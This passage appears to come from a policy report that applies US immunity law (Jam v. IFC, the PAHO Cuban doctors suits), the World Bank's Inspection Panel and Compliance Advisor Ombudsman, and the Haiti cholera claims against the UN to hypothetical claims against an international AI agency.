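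IFC warned that a development bank does nearly everything by commercial means, so the exception would expose most of its work to lawsuits. Roberts called such concerns "inflated". He wrote that a founding treaty can provide more immunity and that some lending, such as conditional loans to governments, may not count as commercial. A suit also needs a sufficient connection with the United States, and the government's lawyer had told the Court that there were "serious doubts" that this one qualified.

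Justice Stephen Breyer dissented. He thought the phrase "as is enjoyed" could not settle the matter because it does not specify when, so he looked at what Congress was trying to do in 1945. Congress wanted new organizations to set up in the United States, and many of them would work mainly by contract. The relief agency that fed and clothed much of postwar Europe had to spend about two-thirds of its budget on American goods and services as a condition of American membership. Breyer doubted that Congress had meant to offer such a body an immunity that could later shrink to exclude its commercial dealings. He also worried that one country's judges, applying their own liability rules, would shape policies that many governments had agreed on.

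Breyer's argument has some force for an AI agency. Commerce is only one of the many things governments do, while an agency that buys chips and sells access to a model would do almost everything through contracts. A group of international lawyers told the Court that the distinction between sovereign and commercial acts is "meaningless" for international organizations because they perform no sovereign acts.

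Breyer preferred a weaker safeguard, under which organizations would keep full immunity but the President could lift it where it was unwarranted. The Gujarat farmers would then have had to persuade a foreign president to act against a bank in which the United States is the largest shareholder. The surge in lawsuits that IFC predicted has not happened, largely because of how lower courts have applied the rest of the test.

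### The test, step by step

1. The court starts from immunity. If a President has designated the organization under the 1945 Act, it is immune unless an exception applies. Once the claimant has made allegations that fit an exception, the organization has to show that the exception does not apply.
2. The court identifies the core of the claim, which lawyers call its "gravamen". This is the conduct that the claimant must prove in order to win.
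3. The court asks whether that conduct is commercial. It looks at the kind of activity, whatever the purpose behind it, and asks whether private parties do the same thing in trade. A government that buys boots for its army is acting commercially.
4. The court looks for a link with the United States. The organization may have carried on the commercial activity there, or performed an act there in connection with commercial activity elsewhere. An act abroad, in connection with commercial activity abroad, is enough only if it had a direct effect in the United States.

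Claimants usually fail when the court decides which conduct their claim is about. In *Saudi Arabia v. Nelson* (1993), a Saudi state hospital recruited a man in the United States, and he alleged that Saudi authorities tortured him after he reported safety defects. He argued that the hospital should have warned him of this risk when it recruited him. The Supreme Court held that his suit was really about the torture. In *OBB Personenverkehr v. Sachs* (2015), a woman bought a rail pass from an American travel agent and was injured at a station in Innsbruck. The Court held that her suit was about what happened in Austria, because selling the pass was not wrongful in itself.

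### Why the plaintiffs still lost

On remand, the Gujarat plaintiffs argued that IFC had approved the loan, released the money and neglected its supervision in Washington. Judge Bates dismissed the suit again in *Jam et al v. International Finance Corporation* (2020), and the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal in July 2021. Judges Rogers and Randolph explained in *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (2021) that the core of every claim, including negligent supervision, was the building and running of the plant in India. They reasoned that the decisions in Washington had only provided money for that conduct, and that releasing the money would not have been wrong if the plant had harmed nobody.

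The plaintiffs replied that a court should look only at the defendant's own conduct. IFC did not run the plant, and they argued that everything it did wrong happened at its headquarters. They asked the Supreme Court to hear the case a second time, and EarthRights' *Reply Brief for Petitioners* cited an "unbroken line of cases" in their favor. The D.C. Circuit had already found that those cases either predated *Sachs* or had different facts, and the Supreme Court declined the request in 2022.

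This result makes claims of bad supervision hard to win. A lender's carelessness hurts people only where the borrower builds something, so the core of such a claim will nearly always be at the building site. The court said that the organization need not have committed the last harmful act, but it gave no example of a supervision claim that would succeed. The villagers whose wells ran dry beside a data centre abroad would lose for the same reason, even if the agency had approved every payment in Washington. If the data centre were in Virginia, they would have a much better chance. The patients would have a similar difficulty because they were injured in clinics in several countries.

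### The Cuban doctors

A claim against the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which is based in Washington, went better for the plaintiffs. In 2013 Brazil began recruiting foreign doctors for poor districts under a program called Mais Médicos ("More Doctors"). Cuba supplied thousands of them through agreements with PAHO, which let the Brazilian government avoid a treaty with Cuba and a vote in its own Congress. In 2018 four of the doctors, by then living in the United States, sued PAHO on behalf of about 3,500 colleagues. They alleged that Cuba had forced them into the program and that PAHO had profited from it.

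The complaint alleged that Brazil paid for the doctors through PAHO's Citibank account in Washington, and that PAHO sent 85 per cent of the money to Cuba and 10 per cent to the doctors, and kept 5 per cent. PAHO argued, much as IFC had, that moving money is harmless in itself and that the forced labor took place abroad. Judge Henderson rejected this for the D.C. Circuit in *Ramona Matos Rodriguez, et al. v. Pan American Health Organization* (2022), because American anti-trafficking law forbids knowingly profiting from forced labor as well as imposing it. PAHO's alleged "moving money for a fee" was therefore unlawful in itself, and it happened in Washington.

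Henderson also held that judges must find the core of each claim separately. The doctors could keep their claim about the money even though the district court had found PAHO immune from their claims that it trafficked them. Someone suing an AI agency would therefore benefit from finding a statute that forbids something the agency did inside the United States. For example, if a statute prohibited selling access to a model that had failed a safety test, a sale in New York might support a lawsuit even if the harm occurred elsewhere.

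The doctors still had to defend their factual claims. PAHO produced bank statements and declarations to show that none of the money had entered the United States, and argued that its 5 per cent was closer to a government's charge than a commercial fee. The doctors asked for more documents, and after nearly two years of failed negotiations the district court ordered PAHO to meet ten document requests, answer two written questions and make one official available for questioning. PAHO appealed against that order as well.

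On 14 August 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to hear the appeal. An organization can already appeal immediately if it loses on the allegations, and again if it loses on the evidence. In *Ramona Matos Rodriguez, et al. v. Pan American Health Organization* (2026), Judge Garcia declined to add an appeal over every document or interview, at least where a court has already found that the complaint describes a valid exception and the requests concern that exception. William Dodge, a law professor who had joined a brief urging this result, called it "a triumph of common sense" in TLB's *D.C. Circuit Holds Jurisdictional Discovery in FSIA Cases Not Immediately Appealable* (2026). Nearly eight years after the doctors sued, no court had finally decided whether PAHO was immune, let alone whether it had done anything wrong, and a small company could run out of money before getting that far.

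### Suppliers and sanctioned contractors

An ordinary business dispute comes closest to the kind of claim the exception was meant for. Nine years before *Jam*, the software company OSS Nokalva sued the European Space Agency. According to *US courts chip away at the crumbling edifice of legal immunity* (2010), the company alleged that the agency had breached its license by passing the software to third parties. The agency claimed absolute immunity, but the appeals court in Philadelphia rejected that claim and refused to follow the D.C. Circuit's older rule (*Oss Nokalva, Inc. v. European Space Agency*, opinion by Judge Sloviter, 2010).

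The listed developer's position is closer to that of the contractors in *Noah Rosenkrantz v. Inter-American Development Bank* (2022). The bank had investigated them for corruption and other misconduct on projects it financed, then imposed severe sanctions. They sued, arguing that the bank had broken its own investigation rules, but the D.C. Circuit held it immune. Since only a public authority puts companies on restricted lists, the developer would probably fail at the third step of the test, wherever the agency kept its list.

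### Changing the default by treaty or presidential order

A founding treaty can give an organization more immunity than the 1945 Act does, but only if the treaty has force in American courts. Some treaties, called self-executing, have that force without further legislation, while others need a statute. The IMF's charter grants it immunity from every form of judicial process, and Congress gave that clause effect by statute. The UN's immunity in American courts rests on the General Convention, which is worded just as broadly.

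PAHO also took this approach, relying on the constitution of the World Health Organization, its parent body, which provides for such immunities "as may be necessary" for the organization's work. Henderson held that the clause was too vague for a judge to apply. The clause also left the details to a separate agreement, the 1947 Convention, which the United States never ratified. The American government supported Henderson's conclusion.

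The customer's ability to sue in the United States could therefore depend on the wording of the AI agency's treaty. If the treaty promised necessary immunities only in general terms, the commercial exception would probably still apply. If it used the General Convention's formula, and was either self-executing or implemented by statute, the customer could not sue unless the agency waived its immunity.

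Under the 1945 Act, a President may withhold, withdraw, condition or limit an organization's immunities, but cannot grant more than the Act allows. Presidents withheld some of the usual protections when they designated INTERPOL, the international police organization, and Intelsat, the satellite organization on which Forethought modelled its AI project. A President could presumably designate an AI agency on condition that it accept arbitration with its customers, though a later President might drop the condition.

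The Act ordinarily covers only organizations in which the United States takes part. WAICO, which the United States has not joined, would therefore have no immunity under it.

### The customer's claim

The shipping company wants to sue the agency over the routing error. This example assumes that a President has designated the agency under the 1945 Act and that its founding treaty does not change the default. Selling a routing service is commercial because private companies do it too. The agency might still dispute this if it sold access only to governments, or only to buyers whose governments accepted its inspections. Courts sometimes apply the rule inconsistently. One appeals court found no commercial activity in a dispute over South Korea's purchase of fighter jets. TLB's *Is Buying Fighter Jets a Commercial Activity?* criticizes that ruling as contrary to Supreme Court precedent.

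Most of the argument would be about where the activity took place. No court appears to have decided a claim of this kind, so the results below are predictions based on the cases above.

| Contract | Servers | Faulty decision | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | United States | United States | The suit can probably proceed |
| United States | Abroad | Abroad | A negligence claim probably fails; a contract claim may proceed |
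| Abroad | United States | Abroad | Uncertain |
| Abroad | Abroad | United States | Probably fails, unless a specific act there was wrongful in itself |
| Abroad | Abroad | Abroad | Fails, unless there was a direct effect in the United States |

A contract signed in New York is not enough for a negligence claim, for the same reason that buying a rail pass was not enough in *Sachs*. The contract helps more if the company sues for breach and the agency had promised to deliver the service, or pay a refund, in the United States. In 1992 the Supreme Court found a direct effect in the United States when Argentina postponed bond payments due in New York. A loss in an American company's accounts would be a much weaker link to the United States.

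If the servers are the only part of the operation in the United States, the company would say that the agency produced the bad route there, much as PAHO allegedly took its fee through a Washington bank. The agency would answer that the servers merely ran a model that its engineers had built and tested badly in Geneva. If it rented the servers from a cloud provider, it could also cite *Wye Oak Technology v. Iraq* (2022), in which the D.C. Circuit held that an "act performed in the United States" must be the foreign state's own act. The law firm Freshfields describes the ruling as a narrowing of the exception. Another appeals court had allowed the same suit to proceed because of the contractor's work in the United States. An agency that rented its servers might therefore be harder to sue than one that owned them.

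Under *Jam*, a faulty decision in Washington is a weak basis for jurisdiction when everything else happened abroad, even if it looks like the best evidence of fault. Randolph wrote in his concurrence that general claims about decisions at headquarters are not enough. The company would have a stronger argument if it could identify a specific act, such as an engineer in Washington switching off a safety check the day before the release. It could also point out that the agency's own product was at fault, whereas IFC's decisions had let another company cause the damage. But if the bad route wrecked a ship off Indonesia, the agency would argue that the case was based on the wreck, which happened abroad.

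The agency would hold most of the evidence about where the relevant activity took place. The 2026 ruling would help the company obtain server records once a court had accepted its allegations as sufficient, although the agency might then claim that its archives were inviolable. Even if a foreign shipping company defeated immunity, a court could dismiss its case because another country's courts were more convenient. The case note on *Jam v. International Finance Corp* describes such dismissals as a likely way for organizations to avoid American lawsuits over events abroad, and American judges give little weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of court.

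The company has a better route if the agency's charter contains a clause like the World Bank's. Under *Mendaro*, a court would ask whether immunity would hinder the agency's own work, and an agency that sells a service needs customers who trust its contracts. The 1945 Act also allows an organization to waive immunity "by the terms of any contract". A large shipping company could ask for such a term before paying, and would then not have to prove where the servers were.

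## The World Bank Inspection Panel and the IFC's Compliance Advisor Ombudsman

Before the Gujarat plaintiffs sued in Washington, they complained to the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), an office inside the World Bank Group that handles complaints about the Group's dealings with private companies. They later relied on the CAO's audit in court. An older office, the Inspection Panel, handles complaints about World Bank loans to governments. Both are complaint mechanisms, which examine complaints from outsiders but are not courts. An AI agency that wanted to give outsiders a way to complain while keeping its immunity could well copy one of them.

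### From the Narmada dams to the Inspection Panel

In 1985 the World Bank agreed to lend India $450 million for Sardar Sarovar, a dam and canal project on the Narmada river. The reservoir would flood the homes of roughly 100,000 people, and protesters in India and abroad argued that many would never receive new land. The Bank asked Bradford Morse, a former head of the UN Development Programme, to lead an independent review. The review concluded in 1992 that the Bank had broken its own rules on resettlement and the environment. India gave up the rest of the loan in March 1993, and that September the Bank's board created the Inspection Panel.

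The Morse review was a one-time exercise that the Bank could have declined to commission. The Panel made this kind of review a standing procedure that residents could start themselves, and kept its central question of whether the Bank had followed its own policies. By May 2026 the Panel had received 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries, or roughly six a year, according to Global Issues' *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026).

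The Panel's current rules are in a resolution that the Bank's board adopted in March 2025 (World Bank, 2025). The Panel has three members of different nationalities, whom the Bank's president nominates and the board appoints for a single five-year term. They may never work for the World Bank Group afterwards, so they cannot gain a job there by favoring it.

### A complaint to the Panel, step by step

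Suppose a government borrows from the World Bank to build a data centre, and nearby villagers' wells run dry. This varies the villagers' case, in which the borrower is a private firm.

At least two people with a common interest must bring a complaint to the Inspection Panel. They must be in the borrowing country, which would exclude a village across the border that draws on the same groundwater. They must first have raised the problem with the Bank's managers, and they must file the complaint no later than fifteen months after the loan closes.

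The villagers must assert that the Bank seriously violated its operational policies, and that the violation has harmed them or is likely to. If the fault is entirely the government's, the Panel cannot hear the complaint. The resolution also excludes guidance notes and good-practice notes from the definition of a policy. If the only instruction for Bank staff to check groundwater in dry districts was in a guidance note, the villagers would have no policy violation to complain about.

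The Bank's managers have 21 business days to answer a complaint. They can argue that they complied, admit failures and promise to correct them, or blame the borrower. The Panel then has 21 business days to recommend for or against an investigation, and the board decides. If the Panel recommends one, the board may review only technical points, such as whether the complainants live in the borrower's country, and not the merits. In April 2026, the board accepted the Panel's advice to investigate a cyclone recovery project in Mozambique and not to investigate an emissions project in Indonesia, according to the Inspection Panel.

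Once the board has authorized an investigation, the villagers and the government can try mediation before it begins. The board created a Dispute Resolution Service to handle this in 2020. Mediation is voluntary and lasts up to a year, with a possible extension of six months. The Bank is not a party to it, and its managers may attend only as observers, with both sides' consent. If the villagers and the government reach an agreement, the Panel closes the case without deciding whether the Bank broke its rules. If they don't, the investigation begins.

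The World Bank Group task force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026), written by outside experts whom the Group's boards engaged, criticized this sequence. Complainants cannot ask for mediation until the Panel has recommended an investigation, and by then they may expect more from the investigation than from mediation.

The Panel's investigators have access to the Bank's staff and to all relevant records. This is an advantage over a lawsuit, where a judge could be denied the same records because the Bank's archives are inviolable. The investigators need the government's consent to visit the site. They measure harm against what would have happened without the project, so they would ask how far the water table would have fallen anyway. There may be no good answer if nobody measured the water table before construction.

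The Panel sends its findings to the board, and the Bank's managers have six weeks to propose an action plan. They must consult the villagers and obtain the government's agreement to any part of the plan that needs its help. The Panel may tell the board whether that consultation was adequate, but it may not recommend remedies, and nothing in the resolution allows it to award compensation.

Meanwhile, the villagers may read the full report at the Bank's office in their country, on two consecutive working days, after signing a confidentiality agreement. They may not copy or photograph it. The Bank publishes the report within two weeks of the board's discussion.

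After that, the managers monitor their own action plan. The board can ask the Panel to check whether they have carried it out, but the Panel first recommended such a check in the year to June 2025, in a case from Togo, according to its *Agility and Resilience During Change*.

### The road in Uganda

A complaint from western Uganda shows how much the process can achieve. The World Bank was financing a road between Kamwenge and Fort Portal, and residents complained that the contractor's workers were sexually abusing local girls, some of whom became pregnant. The Bank cancelled its funding for the project in December 2015, before the Panel had reported. In 2016 the Panel found serious failures in how the Bank had prepared and supervised the work.

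Cancelling the loan did not in itself help the girls, and it took away much of the Bank's influence over the contractor. But the Bank also paid for child-protection services in the area, set up a task force on gender-based violence and tightened its standards for contractors elsewhere. A court could have ordered damages for the girls who sued, but it would have been less likely to change how the Bank supervises road projects in other countries. The Bank had strong reasons of its own to act, because the allegations were appalling and easy for the public to understand, and a complaint about dry wells would attract less attention.

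### The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman

When the Panel began work, it had no authority over the parts of the Group that deal with private companies. These are IFC, which lends to companies and buys shares in them, and the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), which insures investors against political risks. In the 1990s, people in the Alto Bío Bío region of Chile objected to being resettled for the Pangue dam, which IFC had financed. Their complaint added to a wider campaign, and CAO, which opened in 1999, dates its origin to that dispute.

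Complaining to CAO is easier. If IFC had lent to the local firm that built the data centre, a single villager could complain. CAO would check that the project was active, that the problem was environmental or social, and that the project had affected, or might affect, the villager. The villager would not need to identify a policy that IFC had broken.

CAO then meets both sides and explains the choice between mediation and a compliance review of IFC's conduct. Mediation goes ahead only if the firm also agrees. The review starts with an appraisal, in which CAO looks for preliminary signs of harm and of a policy breach. At this stage CAO may wait up to six months while the parties try to settle the matter directly. If a full investigation finds a breach and related harm, CAO recommends remedies, IFC's managers write an action plan and the board approves it. CAO monitors the result.

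| | Inspection Panel | Compliance Advisor Ombudsman |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | World Bank loans to governments | IFC investments and MIGA guarantees |
| Who may complain | Two or more people in the borrowing country | Anyone whom the project affects or may affect |
| Complainant must assert a policy breach | Yes | No |
| Who decides to investigate | The board, on the Panel's advice | The office itself |
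| Can open a case on its own initiative | No | Yes |
| Mediation | Through a separate service, after the board authorizes an investigation | After an initial assessment |
| Can recommend remedies | No | Yes |
| Checks that managers carry out the plan | Only if the board approves | Yes |
| Can order compensation | No | No |
| Open cases, fiscal year 2026 | 10, plus 4 at the mediation service | 46 |
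| Budget, fiscal year 2026 | $5.4 million, plus $4.8 million for the mediation service | $15.2 million |

The caseload and budget figures come from the World Bank Group task force, which attributes the Panel's small caseload partly to its stricter admission rules. The Panel has described itself as a last resort and fears a surge in cases if the board relaxes those rules. The task force disagreed, noting that the Bank's managers already process hundreds of complaints a year through their own service. Neither the Panel nor the CAO hears ordinary staff grievances, so the evaluator would have to go to a staff tribunal or a staff ombuds office.

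### The Mundra audit

CAO's audit of the Mundra loan, published in 2013, found significant gaps in IFC's checks before it made the loan and in its supervision afterwards. The residents later described much the same failings as negligence in their lawsuit. Immunity did not prevent CAO's investigators from examining these failings directly.

CAO's finding that IFC was at fault did not lead to a remedy, and the people near Mundra had no power to enforce it. In 2025 CAO ended twelve years of monitoring. According to CAO's annual report (2025), IFC's actions had not adequately addressed the audit, and the complaints about health, livelihoods and the environment remained unresolved. CAO may close a case when the managers have kept their commitments or when it no longer reasonably expects them to do more, and it closed this case for the second reason.

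### How often complaints lead to a remedy

In the year to June 2025, CAO handled 63 cases in 26 countries and closed 18 of them, more than twice as many as in any earlier year. It received 45 new complaints. Of the 39 it had screened by the end of the year, it accepted 12 and rejected 27, mostly because they repeated earlier complaints. The Panel received eight requests in the same year and registered six.

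IFC and MIGA had put 88 per cent of CAO's recommendations into their action plans, but had fully carried out only 17 per cent of their project-specific commitments. Some of those plans were new, so the second figure should rise. Even so, Janine Ferretti, then head of CAO, cited it as evidence of a persistent "remedy gap". The second figure is more useful to complainants, because managers can include a recommendation in a plan with little effort.

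Mediation has a better record, though it's slow. In Guinea, villagers displaced by a gold mine reached a final agreement in September 2024, after six years of talks. The company agreed to pay the families individual compensation and to finance a development fund. In Togo, more than 400 people complained in 2018 that a port expansion had taken away their livelihoods. All but 160 had dropped out by the time the parties settled in October 2023. The settlement included food packs, a year's health insurance and help starting small businesses.

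Complainants can get money through CAO if the company agrees to pay. According to the World Bank Group task force, in surveys covering 23 mediated cases between 2017 and 2024, companies and community members rated the process and its results about seven or eight out of ten. Campaign groups that had complained gave somewhat lower scores.

### Bridge schools and the policy on remedial action

Action plans usually depend on the borrower, so they become much harder to carry out once IFC has sold its shares or been repaid. *Will IFC's Remedy Framework and Responsible Exit Principles Deliver for Communities?*, by the Bank Information Center, a campaign group that monitors development banks, criticizes IFC for leaving some investments while complaints were still in progress. Some of the people affected did not know IFC was leaving.

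The best-known example is Bridge International Academies, a chain of low-cost private schools in which IFC had invested. In 2020, CAO opened an investigation on its own initiative after reports of child sexual abuse at Bridge schools in Kenya. The Panel could not have done that, and abused children are unlikely to file a complaint with an office in Washington. IFC sold its stake in 2022. In March 2024, the board approved an action plan under which IFC would pay directly for a program to help survivors in the Kenyan counties where Bridge had worked.

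The plan was unusual because IFC accepted a cost it could no longer pass on to a client. In 2025 IFC and MIGA adopted an interim policy that formalizes how they identify and carry out remedial action. According to CAO, they were the first development finance institutions to have such a policy. IFC is still testing it, and the World Bank Group task force expects it to reduce but not end disputes over who should act after an exit. However, an internal policy does not waive immunity, so a survivor whom the Kenyan program missed would be no better able to sue.

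IFC has also paid under pressure from litigation. CAO had examined IFC's loan to Dinant, a palm oil company in Honduras, after reports of violent conflict over land. In 2024 IFC agreed to a settlement with affected families who had sued it in the United States.

### The Cambodian microfinance cases

CAO's most serious recent test began in 2022 with a complaint filed on behalf of 18 Cambodians who had taken small loans. They described aggressive debt collection by lenders that IFC had financed. According to Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia* (2026), CAO investigated IFC's investments in six Cambodian institutions, found extensive harm, and concluded that IFC had not complied with its Sustainability Policy.

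The IFC's board disagreed, saying in a statement on 24 June 2026 that there had been "no policy noncompliance" (IFC, 2026). It still approved a plan to address the harm to the 18 borrowers. The IFC would hire someone to help them renegotiate their loans, and would also help them use Cambodia's complaint services.

Ferretti resigned the next day, stating in *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti* (2026) that she had decided to leave in the wake of the board's decision. Her term was due to end in mid-2026, so she left only a little early, but the head of such an office rarely disagrees with the board so publicly. Dooley (2026), in *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance*, reports that more than 60 nonprofit groups and experts called the decision "a dangerous precedent".

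The board also told CAO to suspend its other cases about protecting microfinance customers and to accept no new ones until the board had discussed the policy. The notice from CAO (2026) lists ten related cases, nine from Cambodia and one from Rwanda. When the board next updates IFC's rules, it will consider whether they should cover such complaints.

The board has some claim to know what the policy covers, since it adopted the policy and its members represent the governments that own IFC. CAO might also have stretched a set of environmental and social rules to fit a banking problem. But the board announced that IFC had broken no rule while leaving open whether the rules should cover the subject. It also had a stake in the outcome that would normally disqualify a judge, because a finding of breach would have strengthened other borrowers' demand for remedies.

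### The merger

On 8 June 2026, two weeks before the Cambodia decision, the Group's boards voted to merge the Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and CAO into one office, which will have a single head and report to the boards. The World Bank (2026) promised that the merger would not affect pending cases and that the new rules would follow a principle of "non-regression", meaning they should not weaken existing protections. The three offices continue under their old rules until the boards approve new ones. The suspension of the microfinance cases a month later was a separate decision.

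The World Bank Group task force found no crisis that made a merger necessary, but it saw advantages in one, such as a single place to complain about projects that both the Bank and IFC finance. At the Nachtigal dam in Cameroon, three offices with different rules had to run a mediation together, including one from the African Development Bank.

Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) reports that civil society groups are still worried about the merged office's independence. If the office adopts CAO's rules, a single person could complain about a government project and the office could recommend remedies, but adopting the Panel's rules would make complaints about private projects harder to bring. Bank Information Center's *Key Standards to Preserve Under an Integration* asks the boards to keep at least CAO's power to open its own investigations. *Nigeria’s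 Ibrahim Pam Named Acting Head Of World Bank Accountability Office* (Dabang, 2026) reported in July that Pam, who chairs the Panel, would also oversee CAO until the merged office had a permanent head. The search for one began in August.

### Judging a lender by its own rules

Both offices check whether the lender followed its written policies. This standard of review (the measure a reviewing body applies) has advantages for complainants. Klabbers described how hard it is to find an international obligation that binds an organization and that it has broken. A complainant to the Panel doesn't have to find one, because the Bank cannot deny that its own policies apply to its staff. The policies are also more specific than a general duty of care, and can set out which studies staff must demand and whom they must consult.

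The main disadvantage is that the lender writes the rules, can change them and, through its board, decides what they mean. A project can also cause serious harm without breaching any policy. If the Bank's staff did every required study and wells still ran dry, the Panel would find the Bank compliant and say nothing further about the cause. By contrast, a court can sometimes hold a company liable even if it followed its own policies.

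Neither office can order anyone to pay compensation. Some defenders of the system would argue that it shouldn't be judged by compensation, because these offices reach people whom courts do not. CAO has handled more than 235 cases in over 60 countries since 1999, and the Panel accepts complaints online in 16 languages. People can file a complaint without a lawyer or a theory about where the wrongful act took place. The Gujarat plaintiffs, who had excellent lawyers, spent seven years in the American courts without a ruling on the merits. Ferretti said that CAO may be the only avenue for many complainants.

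That defence is correct but incomplete, because the offices reach fewer people than it implies. The World Bank Group task force found that people generally struggle to learn that the offices exist, and that no rule requires borrowers or companies to tell them. Fear also keeps people away. Almost half of CAO's cases in the year to June 2025 raised concerns about threats or reprisals, most often from the company.

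The task force also noted that these offices help support the Group's legal immunities. An organization with a complaint mechanism can better justify its immunity. This gives the Group a reason to keep the offices credible, though an office that investigates well but changes little could also satisfy some critics.

### The villagers and an agency without safeguards

In the villagers' case, the AI agency finances the data centre and a local firm builds it, so CAO is the closer model. If the agency had a similar office and a policy on water, the villagers would have a reasonable chance of a finding in their favor. Investigators could check whether the agency had required a groundwater study, read it, and acted when the firm pumped more than it had promised. The villagers might then get a deeper well or a piped supply, but they would receive money only if the firm or the agency agreed to pay.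 Any of these remedies could take several years.

If the agency had no written safeguards, the same office could establish that the data centre had emptied the wells, but it could not find a breach, because no rule would have required the agency to consider water. The board in Washington took much the same position on Cambodia. It accepted that borrowers had suffered harm but denied that IFC had broken a policy, and the 18 complainants received help only as an exception.

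Mediation could still happen, since it does not require a breach, but the firm would have less reason to take part if it knew that no investigation could follow. A villager would then have to rely on the firm's goodwill or on the local courts, which can usually hear a claim against the builder even when the agency is immune.

An AI agency is quite likely to begin without such safeguards. Development banks wrote theirs after decades of disputes over dams and roads, while the draft AI treaties consist mostly of rules for developers and governments. A complaints office would need rules that bind the agency itself. The villagers would need rules on water, electricity and land. The patients would need a rule on how the agency tests a medical model before releasing it, and the inspected developer would need one on how inspectors store what they copy. The agency would also have to drop the Panel's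 requirement that complainants live in the borrowing country, which would make little sense for patients in several countries.

The Council of the World AI Cooperation Organization could probably set up the office fairly easily, by resolution, through its power to add subsidiary bodies. The World Bank's board created the Panel by resolution, without amending the Bank's charter. But a council with that power could also suspend the office's cases, as IFC's board did in July 2026. Writing the office and its independence into the founding treaty would make that harder. The treaty could also require the agency to publish safeguards before it finances its first data centre, and have someone other than its governing council interpret them.

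## The Haiti cholera claims against the United Nations

Section 29 of the General Convention, a treaty, requires the United Nations to provide a way to settle private-law claims, whereas the World Bank's boards chose to create its complaint offices. In 2011 thousands of Haitians brought claims under Section 29 after cholera spread from a UN peacekeeping base. The UN replied that their claims concerned policy and so fell outside Section 29. American courts then held that the UN would be immune even if it had broken its duty under that section.

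### How cholera reached Haiti

Haiti has no record of cholera before October 2010. On 8 October that year, Nepalese soldiers who had trained in Kathmandu during a cholera outbreak began arriving at a camp in Mirebalais to join MINUSTAH, the UN's peacekeeping mission. Philip Alston, a law professor who was then the UN's own independent expert on poverty, describes what followed in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights* (2016).

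Within days, a few villagers who drew water from a stream near the camp's toilets fell ill. On 16 or 17 October, a sanitation company working for the mission emptied the camp's waste tanks. The pit meant for the waste was full, so the driver dumped the load, and much of it ran into the stream and on to the Artibonite River. By the next morning many people downstream had cholera. By 28 May 2016 the UN had counted 9,145 deaths and 779,212 infections in a country of about ten million people. Scientific studies suggest the real death toll was considerably higher.

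Some scientists thought the bacteria already lived in Haitian waters and that the earthquake of January 2010 or heavy rain had activated them. In January 2011 the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, appointed a panel of independent experts to find the source. In May the panel rejected the theory that the bacteria were local and concluded that human activity had contaminated the stream with a South Asian strain. It added that this contamination could not have caused such an epidemic without Haiti's poor water supply, sanitation and health care. It blamed a "confluence of circumstances" and said no group or individual was at fault.

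In 2013 the same experts wrote that people associated with the base were the most likely source, and that by "no fault" they had meant that nobody introduced cholera on purpose. Their original statement was much weaker than it first appeared, because negligence does not require intent. The United Nations (2014) still repeated the original wording in a letter to four human rights experts, and Alston noticed that the letter left out the panel's main finding about the source.

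### The petition and the UN's reply

On 3 November 2011, 5,000 victims petitioned the UN through the Institute for Justice & Democracy in Haiti (IJDH), a group in Boston, and its Haitian partner. According to Alston's paper *Extracting Accountability*, they asked for a fair hearing, compensation, measures to prevent further infection, and a public apology that accepted responsibility. The petition sought at least $100,000 for each death and $50,000 for each survivor.

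The UN took more than fifteen months to answer. In its letter of 21 February 2013, it dealt with the claims in two sentences, calling them "not receivable" under Section 29 because considering them would involve "a review of political and policy matters". IJDH (2013) complained in May that the letter did not explain why. The victims' lawyers also asked for a claims commission, a mediator or at least a meeting. In July the United Nations (2013) refused all three, saying that none was available or necessary for claims that were not receivable.

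Most of the July letter was about aid. The UN had spent more than $140 million on treating and preventing cholera since 2010, and had set up treatment centres and chlorinated water supplies. This work presumably saved many lives, but it gave claimants no procedure for proving their losses and receiving payment, which the petitioners had requested.

### Negligent sanitation or a question of policy

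The General Convention does not define a dispute "of a private law character". In a 1995 report, the Secretary-General said that the UN would not arbitrate political or policy-related grievances, which were usually about decisions of the Security Council or the General Assembly. A trader ruined by UN sanctions would have such a grievance, as would someone who believed the Council had sent peacekeepers too late.

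The cholera claim looks different because anyone who disposes of sewage beside a river has to take reasonable care not to poison the people who drink from it. If a mining company's contractor had dumped the same waste into the same stream, the victims would have sued for negligence, and the company could not have defeated the suit by calling its septic pit a matter of policy. Alston thought the claims plainly belonged to private law and wrote that the vast majority of expert commentators found the UN's legal approach deeply flawed. He called that approach "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating". The UN relied on an internal legal opinion that it never published, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had a better argument than the one in its letters.

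The UN had a stronger defense against another of the victims' complaints, that it had sent soldiers from a country with cholera without screening them. The panel later recommended that the UN screen such personnel, give them antibiotics or do both. The UN declined, citing World Health Organization advice that mass use of antibiotics encourages resistance, and doubts that the available tests could detect carriers without symptoms. A judge might reasonably leave that choice to doctors and administrators.

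None of this explains the waste in the stream, which had a practical remedy. MINUSTAH later installed 32 wastewater treatment plants and began inspecting its own sites, although a June 2015 internal audit still rated its waste management rules unsatisfactory. The UN could have accepted the sanitation claim and rejected the one about screening, but it refused both, and no one outside the UN reviewed that decision. A member state could have pressed for an opinion from the International Court of Justice on what Section 29 covers, but none did. Haiti's government relied on the mission for security, and other governments would have had to help pay if the victims won.

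### How the UN normally handles claims

The UN does pay ordinary claims against its peacekeepers. If a UN truck hits a pedestrian, the mission investigates and a local claims review board decides whether to recommend a settlement. Large payments need approval from headquarters. The process can be quick and does not require a lawyer, but the board is made up of UN staff, so the UN is judging a claim against itself.

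Mission agreements, which the UN signs with host countries, provide for a more independent second stage. Under paragraphs 54 and 55 of the agreement with Haiti, a standing claims commission was to decide private-law disputes that internal procedures had not settled. The UN and the government would each appoint one member and choose the chair together. The UN has put similar clauses in its mission agreements for decades, but no mission has set up a commission. In Haiti, the UN argued that it had no legal basis for creating one because the claims were not receivable, though the commission might have been the right body to decide whether they were.

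In 1998 the General Assembly limited what the UN pays in such cases, in Resolution 52/247:

- Compensation for one person's injury, illness or death may not exceed $50,000.
- It covers economic losses, such as medical bills, lost earnings and burial costs, but not pain or grief.
- The claimant must apply within six months of the injury or of discovering it, and no later than a year after the mission's mandate ends.
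- The UN pays nothing for damage that results from "operational necessity", such as clearing a field to build a defensive position.

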